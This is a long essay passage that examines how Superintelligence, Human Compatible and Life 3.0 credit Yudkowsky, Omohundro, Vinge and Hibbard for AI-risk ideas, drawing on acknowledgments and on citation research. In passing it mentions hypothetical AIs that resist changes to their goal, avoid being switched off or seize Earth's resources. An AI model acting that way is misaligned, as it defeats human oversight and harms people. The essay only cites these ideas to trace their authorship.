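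Bostrom came closer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, and that its designers must therefore give it friendly ones from the start. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. The example, published four years before Omohundro's first paper, includes both resource acquisition and goal protection.

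Bostrom therefore had the example before Omohundro did, but Omohundro was the first of the two to derive a general list of such tendencies from a theory of rational agents. The general thesis in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* draws partly on that derivation, as Bostrom acknowledged in the 2012 article.

### Joint development

Bostrom and Yudkowsky sometimes had the same idea at nearly the same time. In the 1998 discussion, both weighed the harm of delaying superintelligence. Bostrom said people should compare the 150,000 deaths each day with the number of beings who might live in the future, an argument he developed in a paper five years later. Yudkowsky said that after billions of years of waiting, the probability of success mattered more than a delay of centuries.

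They also came to agree that designers should rely on an AI's motives more than on restraints. Two days after Yudkowsky's "wrong answer" message, another member of the list, John Clark, argued that nobody could outsmart a mind vastly more intelligent than their own. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that the solution was to choose the AI's values wisely, so that it would not want to harm people. He pointed out that a society in which nobody wanted to break the law could do without police. In Chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, he made the same distinction between controlling what an AI can do and selecting what it wants. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI of 2001 also depended on good motives, though in December 1998 he had thought it immoral to build in a preference for human survival.

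Bostrom and Yudkowsky later collaborated formally on a chapter about the ethics of AI. They had a draft by 2011, three years before *Superintelligence*, and by then had spent years answering each other's objections. One section of the chapter covers how to make sure that AI operates safely as it approaches human intelligence.

Bostrom's acknowledgments support the idea that the arguments were developed jointly. He describes the membrane around the writing process as "fairly permeable", with ideas from the unfinished book entering a wider conversation and insights from outside entering the text. He thanks Yudkowsky for discussions and Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, for especially detailed comments. Two other MIRI staff members, Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, helped prepare the manuscript.

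Joint development explains the overlap between Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments better than copying or coincidence does. But it wouldn't justify leaving out a credit when one of them clearly had an idea first, as Yudkowsky did with extrapolated volition. When a group develops an idea together, readers tend to credit whoever wrote the most successful book about it. Bostrom avoids this for extrapolated volition by naming Yudkowsky in the main text.

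Bostrom had also been in direct contact with Vinge. In a September 1998 message, Finney (1998) quotes Robin Hanson's complaint that Vinge had answered a critic by referring them to his earlier reply to Bostrom.

### Russell's account of his own route

Russell describes how he came to the problem in the first four pages of *Human Compatible*. He had moved from Birmingham to Berkeley and was reading David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which academics travel between fictional versions of the two places. One character asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they don't know what to say. Russell realized that one could ask the leading figures in AI a similar question: "What if you succeed?"

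Russell and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". According to Russell, it pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. By 2013, he had become convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

That November, he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including an asteroid impact, a cure for ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and suggested that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. In April 2014, he published an article in the *Huffington Post* with Tegmark and the physicists Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking. After that, he writes, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to humanity.

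Oxford published *Superintelligence* three months after the *Huffington Post* article, so the book can't have convinced Russell. Earlier papers could have, or conversations with Bostrom, who thanks Russell in the book for discussions.

Russell's 1995 section is older than Yudkowsky's first essay on the singularity. But asking what happens if AI succeeds is much easier than explaining why success would be dangerous. Russell doesn't say in these pages what changed his mind between the textbook's third edition in 2010 and his 2013 talk. He mentions only the "outsiders" who had begun to worry.

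In August 2013, Russell organised a panel on the effects of AI at the field's main international conference. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), one of the speakers was Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute. So Russell was in contact with that group before the Dulwich talk.

### What Russell's textbook proves

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is much better evidence. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the relevant passages. On page 27, Russell and Norvig write that one concern is guaranteeing that what we create is "really Friendly AI". They cite Yudkowsky and Omohundro for this concern, and they use Yudkowsky's term with his capital F.

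They return to the subject in chapter 26, where they give three and a half pages to the risk that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. They quote Good on the intelligence explosion, credit Vinge with calling it the technological singularity, and mention Moravec and Kurzweil. They report Omohundro's argument that even an innocuous chess program could pose a risk to society, and compare it with a suggestion by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In Minsky's example, a program that has to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, takes over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful computers.

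The passage on Yudkowsky matters most for *Human Compatible*. Russell and Norvig report his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They then warn against giving a program a fixed utility function, because a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But an AI that can revise its own values might conclude that it may kill humans as freely as humans kill insects.

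A commenter on the post objected that Russell and Norvig describe the challenge as one of "mechanism design", with checks and balances, which the commenter didn't think Yudkowsky had said. If the commenter is right, Russell and Norvig were already adding ideas of their own. Either way, Russell had put his name to a discussion of Yudkowsky and the danger of fixed goals nine years before he published a book against giving machines fixed goals.

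Norvig may have drafted these pages, so they don't prove that Russell had studied every paper they cite. But Russell was the book's first author and knew at least that the work existed, so not having heard of Vinge and Yudkowsky can't explain why Vinge is absent from *Human Compatible* or why Yudkowsky is absent from its main text.

Omohundro's case is the clearest. The textbook contains his argument about the chess program, and Russell credits him in *Human Compatible* with the whole idea of instrumental goals. Nothing suggests that Russell worked out the reasoning behind the coffee robot independently, and he doesn't claim he did.

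### Two ideas Russell could have had without Bostrom or Yudkowsky

Russell traces the problem of misstated purposes to Wiener's 1960 paper. In a note to chapter 1, he calls it "a rare exception" to the prevailing view that all technological progress was good. Bostrom quotes the same paper in an endnote, so Russell might have found it there. But Wiener was famous and had published the paper in *Science*, so each author could have found it without the other.

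Russell and Norvig also had their own example of a misstated purpose by 2010. They imagined a machine whose utility function is to minimise human suffering. Because people will always find a way to suffer, the machine's best decision is to kill everyone as soon as possible. *Superintelligence*, published four years later, calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. The example shows that Russell didn't get the idea from Bostrom's book, but he may have got it from Yudkowsky, who had been making similar points for years.

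The stronger case for Russell's independence concerns his proposed solution. In a 1998 conference paper, he raised the problem that researchers now call *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function *R*, which says how desirable each state is. The program then looks for the behaviour that earns the largest expected value of

*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …,

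where *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states it passes through, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Russell turned the problem round. The program observes how someone behaves and tries to work out which reward function that behaviour is maximising.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function. If *R* is zero everywhere, for instance, every behaviour is equally good, so *R* fits anything a person might do. The program needs further assumptions to choose among the functions that fit.

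Russell posed this as a problem about understanding how animals and people behave, and about teaching machines by example, with no obvious connection to controlling a superintelligence. But it gave him the main tool behind the third principle in *Human Compatible*, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. He had that tool three years before *Creating Friendly AI* and six years before Yudkowsky wrote about extrapolated volition.

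He therefore reached the method independently. He proposed it as an answer to the danger of superintelligence later, after co-writing a textbook that discussed Yudkowsky's work on the same danger. His note that Yudkowsky made "the same point" in 2004 fits this history, because it credits Yudkowsky with making the point first without tracing the method to him.

### Hibbard's earlier version

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had a theory much like Russell's seven years before *Human Compatible*. His paper "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best AI safety paper at the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence. On the title page of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he lists MIRI as one of his two affiliations.

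When Russell's book came out, Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compared it with his paper. He found a close match for each of Russell's three principles:

| Russell's principle | Hibbard's 2012 design |
|---|---|
| The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. | The agent maximises a sum of values, one for each person, which it estimates from models of those people. |
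| The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. | A first agent learns about the world without acting. A second takes over once it has a model of everyone's preferences. |
| The ultimate source of information about preferences is human behaviour. | The agent learns its models from its interactions with its environment, including people. |

Russell's and Hibbard's proposals also share smaller similarities. Russell suggests that, in principle, people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Hibbard has his agent show interactive visualisations of possible futures to its models of people and ask the models to rate them. Both also want the machine to give every logically possible preference some probability, however small.

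Similarity doesn't prove borrowing, but judged by similarity alone, the case against Russell would be stronger than most of those against Bostrom. Hibbard published first, and the institute that Russell cites in several notes had given Hibbard's paper a prize. Yet Hibbard doesn't accuse Russell of taking anything. He says his paper has been largely forgotten, and he sees Russell's agreement as "a form of vindication".

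He also says it was a weakness of his paper that it didn't refer to the research on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had started in 1998. Hibbard and Russell probably both began with the worry that people can't write down their preferences correctly, and concluded that the machine would have to learn them. Someone who judged only by resemblance and dates, however, might accuse Hibbard of borrowing from Russell.

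The match on the second principle is looser than Hibbard suggests. His second agent doesn't act until it has a model of what people want, whereas Russell's machine acts while it is still uncertain, and that uncertainty gives it a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. Hibbard also combines people's preferences in a distinctive way. He limits each person's values to the range from 0 to 1 and passes them through a curve that flattens as it rises, so that the machine gains more by helping people who are badly off. If Russell had used the same curve for the same purpose, it would raise a real question about whether he took the idea from Hibbard, but Hibbard doesn't claim that Russell used it.

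### Whom do the authors thank?

The acknowledgments in *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* overlap, but Yudkowsky appears only in Bostrom's.

| Person | Bostrom thanks him for | Russell thanks him for |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Discussions | Not thanked |
| Steve Omohundro, Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec | Not thanked | Not thanked |
| Max Tegmark | Discussions | Reading an early draft |
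| Toby Ord | Discussions and detailed comments | Reading an early draft |
| Nick Hay | Detailed comments | Reading an early draft |
| Andrew Critch | Not thanked | Helping to develop the technical ideas |
| The other author | Discussions | Not thanked |

Russell also omits Bostrom, although he discusses Bostrom's work by name in the book. Unlike Bostrom, Russell doesn't list the people he discussed the subject with over the years. Yudkowsky's absence from this page is therefore weak evidence that he and Russell hadn't talked, and equally weak evidence that Russell was avoiding his name.

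Two of the people Russell does thank had links to Yudkowsky's institute. Hay, who took his doctorate under Russell at Berkeley, had written a post for the Singularity Institute's blog in 2007 about an imaginary machine that collects stamps so effectively that it causes a disaster. Critch became a research fellow at MIRI in 2015 and later joined Russell's centre. Russell was therefore working with people who had discussed the subject with Yudkowsky, even if he never did so himself.

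MIRI has also listed both Bostrom and Russell among its advisers. This confirms that they were in contact with the institute, but it is weak evidence of where their ideas came from, since organisations usually recruit advisers who already agree with them.

### Tegmark's contacts

Tegmark has the weakest claim to independence. He founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with four other people, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had become worried about AI in 2009 after reading Yudkowsky's essays, and later gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. Bostrom thanks Tallinn and Tegmark for discussions. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky attended.

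By the time *Life 3.0* came out in 2017, Tegmark had been in contact with the main people working on the subject for several years, and Bostrom's book had been available for three years. He could have learned about the orthogonality thesis and instrumental goals from any of these people. He doesn't present either argument as his own discovery, and nothing he published earlier suggests that he had reached them before he met the others.

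Tegmark does have his own argument about where goals come from. In chapter 7 of *Life 3.0*, he starts from physics, where a ray of light passing from air into water takes the fastest path, as if it had a goal. He then follows goal-directed behaviour through the evolution of life to machines. This addresses how anything can have goals, but not why a machine's goals would conflict with ours. For that, he relies on arguments that Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had already made.

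## Were names left out to protect the books' respectability?

The three books gained from their authors' academic standing, and Bostrom and Russell knew that standing affects how people receive a warning about AI. There is much less evidence that any of the authors left out a name to protect a book's respectability. Bostrom and Tegmark name Yudkowsky in their main text, so Russell is the only plausible case. But he gives a blogger from Yudkowsky's circle a prominent place in his chapter on the AI debate.

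### How could the explanation fail?

An explanation based on reputation can easily be stretched to fit any evidence, since naming Yudkowsky can be read as a wish to look generous and omitting him as embarrassment. A fair test needs cases in which the author knew someone's work, drew on it, and had reason to think the name would put readers off. Even then, a missing name is weak evidence unless the same author visibly credits a respected person for a similar contribution.

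The accusation also combines three claims: that the books benefited from academic standing, that the authors knew this, and that they removed names because of it. Each can be true without the next. Oxford's name may help sell a book even if its author never considered this, and an author who knows that readers trust professors may still credit everyone he should.

### "An Oxford logo added"

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the sharpest version of the charge in passing, in a June 2022 reply to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people gave Yudkowsky's predictions too much weight. Gwern answered that the organisations working on AI safety would not exist without Yudkowsky, and that everyone else was downstream of him, including Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence*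 was "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added".

Gwern's joke about filing off the serial numbers implies that Bostrom deliberately removed what would have identified Yudkowsky as his source. The phrase comes from thieves filing the serial number off a stolen gun so that nobody can trace it. Fan fiction writers also use it for changing the names in a story based on someone else's characters so that they can publish it as their own.

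Gwern had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, and he is a useful witness to how few people accepted it then. He recalls that even on SL4, a mailing list he places at the far fringe of alarm about AI, many people insisted that any AI would automatically be friendly. But he offers no evidence about how Bostrom chose his citations, and his joke is wrong about the finished book, which names Yudkowsky in the main text of three chapters. Nor did all the ideas start with Yudkowsky, since Bostrom was earlier on the orthogonality thesis.

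The Oxford logo is real enough. The title page of *Superintelligence* prints Bostrom's Oxford posts under his name.

### What did academic standing add?

Journalists used those posts to introduce him. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) says that Bostrom "holds an appointment at Oxford" before it names his book or presents any of his argument. The publisher's description calls the book "profoundly ambitious and original". Goertzel would have disputed "original", since he found little in the book that was conceptually new. However, publicity copy is poor evidence of what an author wanted to claim.

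Scott Alexander, the pseudonymous psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described the value of an author's standing most plainly. In his review of *Human Compatible*, he valued the book partly as "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". *Superintelligence* had filled that role before, he wrote, but its author was a philosopher. Russell's book filled it better because it was more recent and Russell was an expert in the relevant field. On this view, part of the book's value comes from Russell's standing, and a better-argued book by an unknown writer couldn't have replaced it.

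An author can also make an argument respectable through tone, without hiding where it came from, and tone is easy to confuse with standing. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky wrote for "young enthusiasts" who wanted to belong to an exclusive club of very clever people. Bostrom offered closely related ideas to the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world", on themes that would normally "reek of SF". The interviewer who introduced Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia* also remarked on how calm his prose was. Garfinkel observed in his post that people who talk about strange and extreme things are often taken more seriously if they express significant uncertainty, which Bostrom does far more readily than Yudkowsky.

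Goertzel thought the sober tone obscured an opinion rather than a name. He saw an elitist strain in both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, including the idea that a small group might do best to develop advanced AI in secret. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky said this openly, while in Bostrom it stayed in the background.

*Superintelligence* was remarkably well received for a dense book about a marginal subject. The journalist Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and that Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. In October 2015, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. It is hard to say how much of this success came from Oxford, because machine learning was advancing quickly by then and Yudkowsky had written no single work as thorough as Bostrom's.

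The case of Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct large philanthropic grants, comes closest to separating the author's influence from the argument's. He came across the Singularity Institute's ideas in 2007 and found them interesting but not worth funding. In a long public critique in 2012, he listed the institute's lack of impressive endorsements among his objections. He later changed his mind about the danger and, as Garfinkel notes, wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive.

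People in the same forum discussion drew opposite lessons from that analysis. One said *Superintelligence* was the main reason Karnofsky changed his mind, and blamed how Yudkowsky presented the ideas for years of lost support. Gwern replied that Karnofsky had assumed the experts had good arguments against the danger, then moved to San Francisco and found they had barely thought about it. Both accounts could be true. A book from Oxford probably made it easier for a cautious funder to take the subject seriously, but what he learned about the state of the debate also mattered.

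### Did the authors know that standing mattered?

In chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, Russell describes how defenders of AI answered warnings by attacking the people who gave them. An article in *Popular Science* claimed that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried. Russell points out that the writer had spoken to four researchers, all of whom had said that long-term safety was important. A vice president at IBM similarly told the US Congress that anyone who actually worked on machine intelligence would see that it gave no support to the "fear-mongering".

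Russell objects that people who argue this way are trying to refute a message by "delegitimizing the messengers". He adds that Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking know a good deal about science and technology, and that it would be even less plausible to call Alan Turing, I. J. Good, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky unqualified to discuss AI.

Russell plainly chose these names for their standing, but he had to, because he was answering the claim that only ignorant people worry about AI. Naming Yudkowsky, who never went to college, could not have answered it, however much he contributed. Leaving him out doesn't hide his contribution, since the list shows which eminent people were worried, not who thought of what. The omission may still mislead a reader who takes the list for a history of the subject.

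A few pages earlier, Russell openly withholds names, but to protect eminent colleagues' reputations rather than his book's. Under the heading "Instantly regrettable remarks", he collects arguments he considers foolish, such as the claim that superhuman AI is no threat because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He says he won't identify the authors, "all of whom are well-known AI researchers". So he had thought about how naming someone can affect their reputation.

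Bostrom was just as aware of appearances. His avoidance of the word "singularity" is the clearest example in any of the three books of an attempt to protect respectability. But he explained why he avoided the word, and he still named Vinge.

Bostrom also jokes in a footnote to *Superintelligence*, quoted by the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2014), that the people seriously interested in controlling superintelligence seem to come disproportionately from "one extreme end of the intelligence distribution", without saying which end. He adds that "mediocrities and cranks" will flood the field if it becomes fashionable.

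The footnote shows that Bostrom worried about cranks but expected them to arrive later. Haggstrom estimated that hardly more than ten people were then working seriously on the problem, and named Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the two best known. In a group that small, the compliment has to include Yudkowsky, and Bostrom would hardly have written it if he thought Yudkowsky's name would disgrace the book.

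### Does the pattern of names fit?

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Alexander are useful to compare because their credentials differ so much. Yudkowsky has no degree, and Garfinkel thinks some people dismiss him too readily because of it. Omohundro has a doctorate in physics and is a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois. Alexander was a blogger who hid his surname.

| Person | Book | Where the author names him | What we would expect from an author guarding his reputation? |
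|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | *Superintelligence* | Main text | No |
| Yudkowsky | *Life 3.0* | Main text | No |
| Yudkowsky | *Human Compatible* | Notes only | Yes |
| Omohundro | *Superintelligence* | Outside the main account of instrumental goals | No |
| Omohundro | *Human Compatible* | Notes only | No |
| Alexander | *Human Compatible* | Main text and index | No |

The pattern of credit in *Superintelligence* is the opposite of what this explanation would predict. Bostrom leaves the former professor out of his main account of instrumental goals, though it draws heavily on the professor's work, and names Yudkowsky, who has no degree, in three other chapters. In his review, Brundage noted the book's debt to Yudkowsky and called him simply a "researcher".

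Bostrom names Yudkowsky for ideas he takes seriously. He treats Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as a serious option in the book's most important decision, which final goal to give a superintelligence. He also uses Yudkowsky's comparison between Einstein and the village idiot to support his own view of how quickly an AI might improve. A suspicious reader might think Bostrom names Yudkowsky only where the material is strange, such as the scenario in which an AI orders DNA by email, so that any ridicule will fall on Yudkowsky, but the other two examples don't fit that reading.

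Bostrom also kept the strange material. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander called *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book". The book considers whether an AI might destroy humanity to avoid being switched off, freeze everyone so that it wouldn't count as killing them, or convert the entire Earth into computing material. Citing an amateur a few times would have done little further damage to the book's respectability, so Bostrom had little to gain by dropping those citations.

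### Russell's "outsiders"

The best evidence against Russell is his remark, on the second page of his first chapter, that the people worried about superhuman AI by 2010 were "mostly outsiders". He names none of them, but in the same few pages he names his co-author Peter Norvig, the physicists Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Hawking, the novelist David Lodge and the actor Johnny Depp.

Russell could have named some outsiders, since several appear in his 2010 textbook. He also writes that people had "finally begun to consider" the danger, which is unfair to those who had been writing about it for years, including I. J. Good, who raised it in the 1960s.

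But the comparison with the physicists isn't fair. Russell names Tegmark, Wilczek and Hawking because they signed an article with him in 2014, and he could hardly describe the article without naming them. Bostrom is a better comparison, because he was respected and already worried by 2010. He had been running an institute at Oxford for about five years by then, and Russell doesn't name him in this passage either. "Outsiders" means people outside AI research, which includes an Oxford philosopher as well as a self-taught writer.

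The word also helped Russell tell his story. In the next sentence, he says that by 2013 he was convinced that the issue "belonged in the mainstream". The passage explains why it was news that a leading AI researcher had taken up the subject, and listing those who had done so before him would have weakened the point. This reason for leaving names out is related to standing, but it applies equally to respectable and disreputable predecessors.

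Citing Yudkowsky only in the notes would also have been a poor way for Russell to protect his book's respectability. Most general readers in 2019 had never heard of Yudkowsky, so his name in the main text would have meant little to them. The readers most likely to object were Russell's colleagues in AI, whom he hoped to convince, and specialists are the people who check notes.

Russell had been even more open in the textbook. He may have grown more cautious as Yudkowsky became better known and more controversial, or because *Human Compatible*, unlike the textbook, had to persuade people. But the different ways textbooks and trade books cite sources would also explain the change.

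### A blogger in the main text

Russell's treatment of Scott Alexander is the hardest fact to reconcile with the respectability explanation. Alexander wrote for LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, before starting his own blog. In his Slate Star Codex review, he says he became interested in AI safety through "transhumanists and neophiles" who liked to come up with the most extreme scenario possible. If Russell wanted to keep that circle out of the main text, Alexander should have been in the notes too.

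Russell introduces Alexander by name on page 146, at the start of his discussion of people who deny the problem. He quotes a blog post in which Alexander recalls that in 2007 most people responded to AI risk by saying "come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots". On page 153, Russell returns to the post for its list of AI researchers who had raised the issue.

Near the end of the chapter, Russell quotes Alexander's summary of the debate. In it, sceptics and believers both say that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but they make the two points in opposite order. When Alexander reproduced the passage in his Slate Star Codex review, he added "I couldn't have put it better myself" without mentioning that he had written it.

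The index of *Human Compatible* lists Slate Star Codex, with page numbers for the first and last of these passages. So Russell gives a blog more visible credit than he gives Omohundro, whose argument he used almost unchanged.

Alexander's presence in the main text shows that Russell didn't shun the whole circle, but it doesn't show how he felt about crediting Yudkowsky. Russell uses Alexander as a witty observer of the debate and a guide to what AI researchers think, not as the source of an argument about machines. An author might happily quote a blogger's joke and still be reluctant to admit that he got an important idea from an amateur. Alexander's list was useful because the people on it were respectable.

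In his joke about crackpots, Russell tells readers in the main text that people once associated the subject with cranks on the internet. Someone trying to conceal a disreputable past would have left that out. But he doesn't say who the supposed crackpots were, and a reader could finish the chapter without learning that two of them appear in his notes.

### What have people close to the books said about motive?

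An early draft of *Human Compatible* with Yudkowsky in the main text, or a letter from an editor asking Russell to take him out, would be direct evidence. A recollection from someone who worked on the book would also help. Gwern's joke implies that Bostrom removed names on purpose, but it isn't based on any evidence of this kind. The other accounts come from people who knew the authors or their world, and they suggest more innocent explanations.

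In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander called *Human Compatible* a "bizarrely normal, respectable book" and an extraordinary example of good public relations, but he noted that Russell wasn't hiding the weird parts. He thought Russell made the subject sound normal by starting with familiar problems, such as social media and self-driving cars, and then arguing that more capable systems would have the same fault. Russell could order his topics this way without leaving anyone out.

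Alexander then offered a simpler possibility. Perhaps Russell was just describing how he had come to the subject himself, and an account of AI risk looks like this if you have "fewer crazy people in your intellectual pedigree". This can't be the whole explanation, because Russell's textbook shows that he knew the work of some of those people. But he may have known their work without being persuaded by it. If Wiener and his own research did more than Yudkowsky to convince him, he gives them prominence because they influenced him, not to protect the book's respectability.

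Bostrom's collaboration with Yudkowsky is more informative than guesses about Bostrom's motives. The two had already written a chapter together by the time *Superintelligence* came out. Ough, who interviewed Bostrom, writes that Yudkowsky had existed outside academia until then, and that their joint work symbolised the entry of his ideas into it. Signing a chapter with an amateur exposes an academic to more embarrassment than citing him does, because a co-author vouches for the whole argument.

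Bostrom credited Yudkowsky in Superintelligence, and the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, helped with the manuscript and promoted the finished book. The institute would have been less likely to do so if Bostrom had removed its founder's name, though it might have accepted less credit in exchange for a book that would reach a wider audience.

Yudkowsky's later fame can make these decisions look more pointed than they were. In 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a large trade publisher, and by then his name was a reason to buy a book. A reader who discovers him through that book and then reads *Human Compatible* will notice his absence from the text much more than an ordinary reader would have in 2019.

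### Critics who see a hidden origin

Some critics think the field obscures its origins more generally. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence to a bundle of overlapping movements, including effective altruism, transhumanism (which aims to use technology to overcome human limits) and transhumanism's Extropian branch. They argue that the bundle has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

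The transhumanist Jim Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory because it treats people with very different politics as members of a single movement. The connections are easy to document, and the disagreement is mostly about what they mean. According to Ough, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both joined the Extropians in the 1990s, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In its early years, the Future of Humanity Institute worked mainly on the ethics of enhancing human beings.

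The history therefore supports Gebru and Torres on where many of these people met, but it doesn't show that Bostrom concealed the connection. He published a history of transhumanist thought under his own name in 2005, and two of the researchers he hired at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, were also Extropians. In *Superintelligence*, he names Vinge, Kurzweil, Moravec and Yudkowsky, whom he would have left out first if he had wanted readers to overlook the connection.

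Wilks (2019), a British AI researcher lecturing at Gresham College in London, argued that science fiction was one of the motives behind the revival of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A cautious author might want to avoid this association too, but Russell makes no effort to. He opens *Human Compatible* with the plot of a comic novel, and soon afterwards describes shrinking into his seat in a Boston cinema while anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley professor on the screen. Later he traces the name of Musk's "neural lace" to the science-fiction novels of Iain Banks, and he names the novelists and actors in his main text.

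## Would ordinary citation habits produce the same pattern?

Ordinary citation habits would produce most of the pattern in *Human Compatible*. Russell credits famous professors only in his notes, as he does Omohundro, and in the two chapters closest to the subject he leaves academics unnamed more often than he does non-academics. Habit doesn't explain as well why he gives no note for the worried "outsiders" of 2010, or why he credits the wrong person with the hard takeoff.

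### How ideas lose their authors

The sociologist Robert Merton described one way an author's name can be lost without anyone wishing to hide it. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, he defined *obliteration by incorporation* as the loss of the source of an idea, method or finding once it becomes accepted knowledge. For example, biologists write about natural selection without citing Darwin because every reader knows the idea was his. When the author is less famous, later readers may know the idea but never learn the name. Merton suspected this happens less in the social sciences than in the natural sciences, but admitted nobody yet knew.

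Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) measured the effect on a large scale in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*. They define a *hidden citation* as a case where a paper's text clearly credits a discovery but doesn't cite the publication it came from. They used machine learning to find catchphrases that allude to particular discoveries, then matched each phrase to the paper that introduced the discovery. For influential discoveries, hidden citations outnumbered formal ones.

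Merton's explanation fits the word "singularity", which was so common by 2017 that Tegmark could use it without thinking of Vinge. It is less convincing for the argument about instrumental goals, which many AI researchers in 2019 had either never heard or rejected. That argument was hardly accepted knowledge outside the small circle of people who worked on AI risk.

Omohundro's case is also the reverse of a hidden citation, because Russell gives a full reference to Omohundro's papers but doesn't name him in the text. Russell does make hidden citations to Bostrom on pages 150 and 167, where he quotes *Superintelligence* by title without a note, so a count of the references alone would miss them.

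Merton also named the *Matthew effect*, the tendency for a famous scientist to get more credit than an obscure one for a similar contribution. The name comes from the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will be given more. Merton's own 1968 paper on the subject is an example. It drew heavily on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, but he published it under his name alone. He later wrote that she should have been a co-author.

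The Matthew effect could explain why readers associate the case for AI risk with Bostrom and Russell. Neither of them would have to plan this, because other writers repeat the names they already know.

### Citing to persuade

Authors also choose sources that will convince their readers. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977 that scientists cite work their audience already regards as authoritative to help persuade it that their own results are sound and important. White (2014), in *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric*, quotes Gilbert's point that an author who cites one collection of papers is "implicitly displaying an allegiance" to the part of the scientific community that values those papers.

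This view would help explain why Russell gives Turing and Wiener so much space. AI researchers respect both men, so a warning from either is harder to dismiss than one from a stranger.

Gilbert's theory makes it difficult to distinguish ordinary habit from respectability management. An author who cites to persuade adds names that will help with a particular audience, while an author who is guarding his reputation removes names he would otherwise have included. Either could cite Turing and not Yudkowsky. But if an author also omits people whose names would help him, or at least do him no harm, he probably isn't sorting people by reputation.

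Russell had a reason to avoid looking like a member of a camp. In 2016, advisers to the British prime minister told him they worried that the AI debate was starting to resemble the one about genetically modified crops. He thought they had a point, and in chapter 6 he warns that the debate could split into hostile "pro" and "anti" tribes. Naming Yudkowsky prominently might have placed Russell in one of them. But there is no evidence that he thought about his citations this way, and he quotes Scott Alexander, who came from the same circle as Yudkowsky.

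Because people sometimes cite work to persuade readers, a citation is also weak evidence of influence. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* reports earlier research showing that many citations are rhetorical and reflect little or no influence on the people citing. Russell's warm treatment of Turing therefore doesn't prove that he learned the argument from Turing.

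### How authors rate their own references

*The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles* describes a more direct method, in which researchers asked 49 psychologists to rate the importance of every reference in one of their own empirical papers and give their main reason for citing each one.

The psychologists rated references they had cited for a conceptual idea, or to justify their methods and data analysis, as more important than those cited for general background, limitations or future research. Where a reference was cited, how often and at what length all helped to predict its importance, though less well for self-citations.

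By these standards, Omohundro's place in *Human Compatible* is odd. Russell cites him for a conceptual idea, the kind of reference the psychologists thought important, but only once and where few people will look. Judging by position and length, a reader would guess that Omohundro mattered less to the book than Kevin Kelly, a magazine editor whose argument Russell discusses for most of a page and then rejects.

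The study is a limited guide to these three books because its 49 participants were writing for journals, where every reference is formal and readers are specialists. They also rated only the references they had included, so the study has no data on the sources they left out.

### Famous versions and informal ones

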